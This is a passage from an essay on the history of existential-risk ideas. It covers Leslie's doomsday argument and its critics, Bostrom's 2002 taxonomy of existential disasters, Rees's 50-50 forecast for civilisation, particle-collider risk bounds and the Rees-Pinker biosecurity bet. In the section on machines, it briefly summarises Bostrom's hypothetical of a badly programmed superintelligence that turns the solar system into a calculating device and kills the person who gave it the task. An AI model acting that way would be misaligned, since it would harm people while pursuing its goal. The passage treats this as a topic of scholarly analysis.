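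To turn this into a calculation, we have to assume that each of us should reason as if we were a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Nick Bostrom later called this the self-sampling assumption. If the total number of humans is N, every birth rank from 1 to N then has a likelihood of 1/N. Let S be the hypothesis of a short history with a total of N₁ people, and L the hypothesis of a long one with N₂. Bayes' rule gives the probability of S once we take our birth rank r into account:

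P(S | r) = [P(S) × 1/N₁] ÷ [P(S) × 1/N₁ + P(L) × 1/N₂]

Bostrom works through an example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and that the evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5%. The larger total is 1,000 times the smaller, so multiplying everything by N₂ gives:

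P(S | r) = (0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 50 ÷ 50.95 ≈ 98%

The exact birth rank makes no difference as long as it is below both totals. The prior probability matters a great deal, and if it had been 0.1%, the result would have been only 50%. The smaller total need not mean that the end is near, because it leaves room for another 140 billion births, which would take more than nine centuries in a world of 12 billion people who live to 80.

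The astrophysicist Richard Gott, who published a similar argument in 1993, left out the prior probability. Since our species had existed for about 200,000 years, he inferred with 95% confidence that it would last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. Bostrom objects that this ignores everything else we know about our prospects. Leslie's version starts from that knowledge, so he needed the survey of dangers.

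### From 98% to 30%

In the book, as Bracewell quotes it, Leslie felt inclined to say that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which other writers usually cite as a 30% risk. But in the February article, he wrote that he had moved from 5% to 40%. He never put the risk at 98%.

The two texts differ less than they seem to. "Perhaps as high as" makes 70% the top of his range for survival, so 30% is the bottom of his range for extinction, and 40% falls within that range. He also began with the same estimate in both. He told Smith that his estimate was 5% before he considered the doomsday argument and 30% afterwards. He explained that it rose no higher because the universe might well be significantly indeterministic.

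Leslie did not mention indeterminism in the article, but he seems to have made a similar allowance for it there too. He contrasted an early extinction, in which one in ten of all humans would be our contemporaries, with a long history in which one in 10,000 might be. The ratio is again 1,000, which would raise a 5% risk of extinction to 98%. Raising the risk from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by only about 13, and raising it to 30% multiplies them by about 8. Both estimates look like judgements rather than calculations, and Bracewell complained that Leslie had sidestepped the standard methods and merely said what he felt.

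Indeterminism matters because our birth rank can be a random draw only if the total number of humans is fixed, and it is not yet fixed if the length of human history depends on events that are still undetermined. The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines an experimenter who fills ten rooms with people and then tosses a truly random coin to decide whether to fill 990 more. She cannot give you an equal chance of being in any of the thousand rooms, because when she fills the first ten she doesn't know whether she will use the rest. Olum suspects that this problem led Leslie to make his concession.

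Bostrom denies that indeterminism weakens the argument, but Leslie relied more and more on the concession that it does. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he thought humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), he wrote that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

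At a constant rate, a 30% risk over five centuries is about 7% per century (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). Some summaries give 9%, which would mean 38% over five centuries. The original 5% comes to about 1% per century. But Leslie did not expect a constant rate. He called the next century and a half "a period of grave danger" and thought that if humanity got through it, it would have an excellent chance of surviving for many millennia (quoted by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen in *Doomsday rings twice*, 2020). If the whole 30% fell within those 150 years, the rate would be about 21% per century. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average estimate of 5% in March 2026 for extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

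### Who counts

The calculation requires us to decide which people belong in the total, a group that philosophers call the reference class. No sharp line separates early humans from apes, and our descendants may change a great deal. Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He expected ordinary humans to fill the next few centuries unless disaster struck, and he thought machines were unlikely to think in ways that would lead people to call them human. Bostrom replied that many specialists expected such machines before 2050.

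Leslie also held that we may choose the reference class to suit our question. If you want to know how many red balls an urn contains, you must decide whether pink counts as red, but the calculation works either way. Similarly, we can include or exclude descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence.

Different classes can, however, give incompatible answers to the same question. If you take the class of everyone born in the same week as you or later, you are one of its earliest members, so the argument makes the end of humanity look imminent. Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, answered that the prior probability of humanity ending in that particular week is tiny enough to prevent an absurd result. Bostrom showed that this answer fails because a single prior probability cannot correct for every class we might choose. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance of extinction before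 2100, and you are sure that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does. Counting all humans gives one revised probability of extinction before 2100, and counting only the people who know this gives another.

A later defence, *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), compares birth rank with latitude. A person born at 56 degrees north can belong to many groups, and in each the number born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north. The comparison supports Leslie's claim that different groups can be used to answer different questions, but it doesn't help when two groups must end on the same day.

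The choice of class also affects what "doom" means. Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that our descendants might put computers in their brains before they settle the galaxy, and that this might exclude them from the class. The argument would then give no reason to doubt that they will settle the galaxy. Bostrom adds that a much smaller population could last a very long time without greatly raising the total number of people who ever live. So even if the argument is sound, it is consistent with outcomes other than extinction.

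### A probabilistic illusion

Mark Greenberg (1999), in the London Review of Books, called the argument a case of "probabilistic illusion". If an urn holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls, drawing ball 3 is evidence for 10 only if the draw is random and ball 3 was certain to be in the urn either way. If the smaller set could instead be any 10 of the 100 balls, ball 3 would have only a one in ten chance of being in it, which exactly offsets its greater chance of being drawn if it is there. Drawing ball 3 would then not be evidence of how many balls the urn holds.

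Greenberg argued that the human case cannot meet both conditions. If you could have been anyone in a history of trillions of people, you would probably not have existed in a short one. But if the first 100 billion people would be the same individuals in a short history or a long one, you would have your present birth rank in both, so it is not evidence for either.

Leslie replied that we should ask only how likely a person is to be alive now, given that she was born human. He thought it offended intuition that anyone's chance of being born should rise with the total number of humans. Greenberg answered that Leslie's own assumption implies this, because someone who is equally likely to have any birth rank in a long history must have had a smaller chance of existing in a short one.

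Leslie had a better defence in a thought experiment about amnesia, which Bostrom (1996) sets out in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. A woman in an isolation chamber does not know her birth rank. If she learned that it was 50 trillion, she would know that the total number of humans who will ever live was not 200 billion. Learning that it is only 60 billion must therefore make the smaller total more likely than it was before. This follows from elementary probability and shows that a birth rank can be evidence for someone who might have had a different one.

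We have never been in her position, because anyone who knows as much about the world as we do also has some idea when in human history they live. In 2002 Bostrom tried and failed to describe a situation that would force a sceptic to reason as she does. The philosopher Elliott Sober went further in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003), arguing that any claim about how we were sampled has testable consequences, and that the tests count against both Leslie and Gott.

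### Weighting by the number of observers

The thought experiment also leaves open what the woman should believe before she learns her rank. The philosopher Dennis Dieks suggested in 1992 that she should already favour the larger total, because it gives her more chances to exist. Bostrom named this the self-indication assumption: the fact that you exist is some reason to think that there are many observers. Its simplest version multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of people it contains. With the same numbers as before:

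| Stage | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 5% | 95% |
| After multiplying by the number of people | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After taking birth rank into account | 5% | 95% |

The weights in the second stage are 0.05 × 200 billion, or 10 billion, and 0.95 × 200 trillion, or 190 trillion. The birth rank then divides the first weight by 200 billion and the second by 200 trillion, which leaves 0.05 and 0.95. Kopf, Krtous and Page made an early case against the argument along these lines in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), and they record that Carter, Leslie and Gott still disagreed.

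One of Leslie's replies was that merely possible people cannot find themselves anywhere. Suppose God tosses a coin once and creates either ten people or a thousand. Only one group exists, so nobody learns anything about the coin from being alive. Leslie accepted that many tosses would be different. Large and small groups would then both exist, and most people would be in large ones. Olum finds it odd that the right probability for one toss would differ so much from the betting odds that would pay off over many tosses.

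Leslie also objected that the assumption turns any chance that there are infinitely many observers into a certainty. Bostrom illustrated a similar problem with a "presumptuous philosopher". Two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher tells the physicists to cancel their experiment because he is already sure that the theory with more observers is right. Olum largely accepts this result, though he suggests that theories proposing larger universes might be less plausible to begin with.

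But the doomsday argument, which Leslie defends, has an equally strange consequence. Olum imagines a gambler who, if she wins at fair dice, will spend her winnings on space colonies and so greatly increase the number of future people. According to the argument, she should expect to lose, because winning would make her an exceptionally early human.

Several recent writers reject the argument without going as far as Olum. *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that there is any rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to who or when one is, once everything else is known. If this is right, we are not rationally required to accept the self-sampling assumption. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats a person's knowledge of her birth rank as part of the description of who she is. On this view, her existence rules out any total number of humans below her rank but does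 not favour one larger total over another. Mogensen also thinks that Carter and Leslie's argument has a crucial flaw, but he develops a related argument that starts from how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever live.

Philosophers have not agreed on what the mistake is, and a few have thought there isn't one. Antony Flew, whom Smith quotes, found the argument "manifestly valid". But because it needs an assumption about random sampling that nobody has shown we must accept, and a reference class that nobody knows how to choose, it doesn't justify raising the estimated probability of extinction from 5% to 30%.

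### The case without the argument

Without the doomsday argument, Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction over five centuries falls from 30% to 5%. If extinction would prevent Sagan's 500 trillion future lives, the expected loss is 150 trillion lives at 30% and 25 trillion at 5%. Anyone who weighs risks by expected loss has ample reason to act at either figure. In connection with Leslie, Bostrom mentions measures such as nuclear disarmament and an early-warning system for objects on course to hit the Earth, and the case for these does not depend on birth ranks.

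The survey of dangers is also independent of the argument, though some of its entries are much more credible than others. Reilly reports Leslie's calculation that humanity would die out by 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) reaches almost the same date, 2394, by projecting a recent five-year fall in the number of small children relative to adults. Both calculations extend one trend for nearly four centuries and leave out the possibility that groups who keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population.

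The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, broadly agreed with Leslie's book but rejected its doomsday argument. He complained that Leslie had neglected Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about vast populations with lives barely worth living. The complaint is serious if Leslie bases the duty to continue the species on the principle that more good lives are always better. But we can oppose extinction on the weaker claim that a future with many good lives is better than an empty one, without holding that every additional person improves the world.

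## Bostrom and Rees, 2002-2003: a defined concept and a public warning

Leslie wanted to know how likely humans were to die out. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asked what could permanently ruin humanity's future, whether or not anyone survived. A year later Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, told a much larger audience that civilisation had no better than an even chance of lasting the century. His odds are easily mistaken for an estimate of existential risk in Bostrom's sense, but they concern the collapse of civilisation, which need not ruin humanity's future permanently.

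### More than extinction

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer, which Schell had feared might end the species, is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom also applied "terminal" to nonfatal outcomes, such as a life sentence or the permanent enslavement of a people, so his definition covers lost potential as well as extinction.

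Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. He uses "posthuman" to describe a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war |
| Crunch | Humans live on but never become posthuman | A world government that halts technological progress |
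| Shriek | A posthuman world realises a tiny part of what was possible and desirable | A superintelligent machine with faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what we value | Competition that eliminates every unproductive activity |

The older idea of extinction does not cover a lasting tyranny. Suppose a fundamentalist movement takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible. People go on having children, perhaps for millions of years, so Schell's "second death" does not occur, and all of Sagan's 500 trillion future people might still be born. Schell had believed every repressive system would eventually change, but Bostrom thought technology might one day prevent such change.

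Bostrom's concept is in one respect narrower than extinction, because it concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life". The last human being could die without an existential disaster if worthwhile successors carried on. Leslie had worried that machines without consciousness might replace us. Bostrom classed a similar outcome as a "whimper". In an appendix, he described how competition could favour beings who waste no effort on anything we value and who may not be conscious.

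Under the wider definition, nobody can recognise a shriek without first deciding what is desirable, as Bostrom admitted. He also counted "technological arrest" as a crunch so, oddly, a society that stayed free, healthy and peaceful for a billion years with the technology of 2002 would have suffered an existential disaster. Almost everyone would regard extinction or endless tyranny as a catastrophe, but only someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future would say the same of the peaceful society. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), published in *Global Policy* in 2013, changed the wording to the loss of potential for "desirable future development" but kept permanent stagnation on the list.

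Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. He did not base the figure on the doomsday argument, which he thought did not apply to our actual situation. His figure is higher than Leslie's initial 5% partly because it covers more outcomes and partly because he took future technologies more seriously. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first on his list of bangs.

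Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under this rule a 1% risk is better than a 10% risk, so it avoids the problem with Schell's infinite stake. Because Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, other goods still carry some weight.

Bostrom's most troubling recommendation was that powerful states should be ready to use force. In his example, a laboratory has built advanced nanotechnology, others will soon follow, and no defence exists against machines that could destroy the biosphere. If a country refused to regulate its research and persuasion failed, Bostrom thought a coalition could attack it before it had done any violence. He wanted minimal force and suggested compensating the country's people. But the attackers would judge for themselves how great the danger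 was, and Schell had warned that governments could excuse almost anything in the name of human survival.

### What Bostrom took from earlier writers

Bostrom's clearest debt is to Leslie. He thanked Leslie for comments, called *The End of the World* excellent, and referred readers to its opening chapters for the dangers and its fourth chapter for the ethics of extinction. He also cited the book on the size of the world's plutonium stocks. He mentioned the possibility of nuclear winter but did not cite Schell, Sagan or Parfit.

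In the later paper, Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with extinction, and introduced it as a point similar to his own. The quotation cannot show that the 2002 concept came from Parfit. Some of Parfit's thinking may have reached Bostrom through Leslie, who had commented on a draft of *Reasons and Persons*, though neither paper says so.

Bostrom's references suggest that he drew the idea of lost potential from another group of writers. He cited Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge on machine intelligence, and the *Transhumanist FAQ*, of which he was the main author, on the meaning of "posthuman". Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. This ambition gives them a reason to fear permanent stagnation, one that Schell and Sagan, who were trying to prevent a nuclear war, did not have.

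### Even odds for civilisation

Rees called his book *Our Final Century?*. His British publisher removed the question mark, and the American one changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because, Rees joked in the New Statesman (2014), Americans want instant gratification. The British subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, misdescribed his estimate, which was about civilisation rather than human survival. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003), a review by the former diplomat Crispin Tickell, quotes the sentence in which Rees put the chance that today's civilisation will last until 2100 at "no better than 50-50".

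Rees corrected the misreading in an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*. When the interviewer called the odds of survival horrendous, he replied that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. He also gave a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, which is a weaker claim than the sentence in the book because a civilisation might survive such a setback and rebuild.

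Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he explains that Rees's one in two covered any kind of collapse, whereas his own figure covers only extinction and collapses from which humanity could never recover. Much of what Rees feared would therefore be endurable in Bostrom's terms, and the gap between Rees's 50% and Leslie's 30% does not show that Rees was more pessimistic about the species.

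Rees was alarmed mainly because technology was giving small groups, and even individuals, the power to do enormous harm. In an article for Times Higher Education shortly before the book came out, Rees contrasted this with the Cold War, when only a handful of leaders could start a nuclear war. If millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrationality or error could kill everyone. The harm could come from "terror", such as a fanatic releasing an engineered virus, or from "error", such as well-meaning researchers letting a virus escape from their laboratory.

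The danger from a technology can grow as more people gain access to it, even if human nature gets no worse. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If a thousand people have access, the risk is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If a million do, it is 63% in a single year. These figures hold only if people act independently and defences do not improve as access spreads.

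Rees thought the extreme case might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very tall house of cards. Much sooner, he expected the less dramatic threat of millions of people able to cause as much damage as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. If such attacks kept happening and nobody could prevent them, society might corrode and regress without any single great disaster.

This is a good argument that the risk is rising, but the 50% figure does not follow from it. Tickell doubted the figure because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognised the problems. Rees told Vision that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether things would improve or end in some kind of catastrophe. On that account, the figure reflects his uncertainty more than any calculation, and someone equally uncertain could have chosen 30% or 70%.

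Rees also cared about what might be lost in the very long run. In *Our final hour* (2003) he imagined something killing the first aquatic animals to crawl onto land, which would have jeopardised the evolution of everything that later lived there. He wrote that the posthuman potential is so immense that not even a misanthrope would want human actions to foreclose it. This is close to Bostrom's concept, but Rees's 50% was not an estimate of the chance of losing that potential.

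### One chance in 50 million

Rees had studied one possible scientific accident in 1983, when he and the astrophysicist Piet Hut examined the expanding bubble that Leslie later feared a particle accelerator might create. They concluded from natural collisions between cosmic rays that this was extremely unlikely. By 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, and public concern had turned to "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind. In a 2018 book quoted by Euronews (2018), Rees described the result as an Earth shrunk to a ball 300 feet across. He conceded that such disasters were unlikely but thought the stakes too high to ignore them.

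The bound of one in 50 million that Rees discussed comes from *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz. If collisions between heavy nuclei made dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays should have been making them for billions of years, and some of the strangelets would have destroyed stars. The three physicists used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode to calculate that ten years of experiments had less than a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth quickly. They called this bound "safe and stringent".

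The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's population. The same multiplication with Sagan's future people gives a much larger loss:

(1 ÷ 50 million) × 6 billion people alive = 120 lives

(1 ÷ 50 million) × 500 trillion future people = 10 million lives

The second figure is about 83,000 times the first only because it also counts people who would never be born. The physics and the probability are the same. Someone with a person-affecting view can use the figure of 120, while someone who accepts Sagan's sum has to treat the risk like a disaster that kills 10 million.

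Even the smaller figure supports Kent's argument. He thought it clear that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so a risk as large as the bound should be unacceptable too. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths is the ordinary way to weigh a risk, though Alvaro de Rújula, who also led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a handful of people. A regulator equally strict about killing everyone would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The collider bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, two million times higher. If future generations count, Kent's limit falls to 10⁻²².

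The figure of 120 deaths is based on an upper bound on the risk, so it does not mean that the collider was likely to kill that many people. The true risk may be zero, as Kent said it was if current theory is correct. The evidence shows only that a risk above the bound would probably have had visible effects. Confusing a bound with an estimate can also make an experiment sound too safe. Dar and his colleagues said that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that time a bound of one in 50 million per decade would allow up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

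The ceiling is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how strangelets would form, move and survive. Brookhaven's own reviewers, Wit Busza and colleagues, used the survival of the Moon to calculate ceilings under different assumptions, which ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 2 in 100,000. An earlier version of their review had gone as high as one in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew that description after Kent objected, and in the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* they declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They argued instead from theory that well-established physical laws firmly exclude a disaster.

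Theory can be wrong as well. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), pointed out that a safety argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For the Large Hadron Collider, the much more powerful machine at CERN, they supposed that only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious flaw. They thought it overly bold to put the chance of disaster given a flaw below 0.15% without further argument. The last term is then 0.0015 × 0.0001, or about one in 7 million, so the total exceeds the Brookhaven bound even if the first term is zero. The 0.15% is the weakest part of the estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most ways of being wrong about particle physics would not destroy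 the planet. But they do establish that nobody should quote a probability of one in a billion when the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much higher than that.

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposed to run it. In 2002, Bostrom similarly suggested a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous experiments.

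### A bet on a million casualties

Rees made one prediction that people could check within a few years. In the book, as quoted in Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, he staked $1,000 that by 2020 an instance of bioerror or bioterror would have killed a million people. The terms on the Long Bets website use the looser word "casualties" and require a million of them in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

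The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to go to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, gives Pinker's reasons. He thought that people regard pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which distorts the odds. He pointed out that doomsday predictions such as those about the millennium bug had failed, and argued that a specific kind of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees answered that in biotechnology, as in finance, one rare event can wipe out many years of gradual gains.

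Rees and Pinker disagree about the risk of such a disaster, which depends on how many people could cause one and how likely each of them is to do it. Pinker stressed that malice and skill seldom go together. That is a strong reply about terrorism, but it has little bearing on accidents, because the people most likely to cause a laboratory accident are skilled and mean no harm.

Covid-19 then easily passed the threshold. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed at once to wait because neither could dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June they thought the bet might never be settled, and neither seems to have announced a result since. The World Health Organization's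 advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025. As 23 of its members explain in *COVID's origins*, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted from *Nature*, most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. That evidence favors Pinker, but the group left the question open because it was still waiting for information it had requested from China.

Neither result would be much evidence for or against Rees's 50% estimate. Covid-19 was far more devastating than the event he had bet on, and civilisation survived it, so a pathogen would have to be much worse to cause a collapse.

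### Machines as danger and as heirs

Bostrom was more definite than Rees in counting superintelligent machines among the dangers. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth on his list of bangs. In his example, someone tells a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Yet he also wanted superintelligence early, because he thought we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help us deal with other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

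Machines were a smaller part of Rees's warning. Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse* summarises a June 2003 Reuters story that lists "rogue machines" after nuclear terrorism and engineered viruses among the threats he named. Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, also discussed machines as possible descendants of humans, suggesting that settlers on Mars, beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, would modify their bodies and perhaps download themselves into machines.

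In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The centre's name uses Bostrom's term, which Rees later used as the title of a conference paper. His forecast has hardly changed. In an interview about his 2018 book, which CSER quotes, he expected "a bumpy ride through this century" and thought we would be lucky to escape at least some catastrophic setbacks. The phrase appears again in his 2021 article with Pinker, which describes the world as unprepared for the challenges of biotechnology.

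### How old is the idea?

Historians disagree about how much of this was new. Thomas Moynihan, in *X-Risk* (2020), traces the idea to the Enlightenment. People had often imagined the end of the world before then, but usually as a divine judgement that gave history its meaning, or as one turn of a cycle. According to Moynihan, extinction became thinkable when people stopped assuming that nature would always preserve or restore whatever was valuable. Diderot only partly gave up that assumption. He allowed that humans might die out, but expected them to appear again after hundreds of millions of years. In 1796 Georges Cuvier used fossil elephants to argue that species had vanished. Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) describes the last people dying after the sun goes out, and in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) a plague leaves a single survivor.

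Rees's conference paper *Existential Risks* opens with a lecture that H. G. Wells gave in 1902. Wells called all the past "but the beginning of a beginning" and warned of global disaster. The idea that a catastrophe could end humanity near the start of its history was therefore in print a century before Bostrom's paper.

Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), puts more weight on the break. Torres separates the question of whether humans could die out from whether it would be bad, and argues that Bostrom's concept grew out of transhumanism. The 2002 paper bears this out. Three of its four kinds of disaster are defined in terms of posthumanity, and a permanent failure to develop the necessary technology counts as a disaster in itself. In his announcement of the paper, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'", presenting the category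 as his own.

Moynihan is right that the fear of extinction and the hope of a long future are much older than 2002. Sagan and Parfit had also judged extinction by the future it would prevent in the 1980s, before Bostrom did. But Torres has the better case about the definition. Schell wanted to save a common world in which people are born, love their children and leave something behind them. He would have had no reason to call it a catastrophe if that world lasted a billion years without becoming posthuman, but Bostrom's definition counts it as one.
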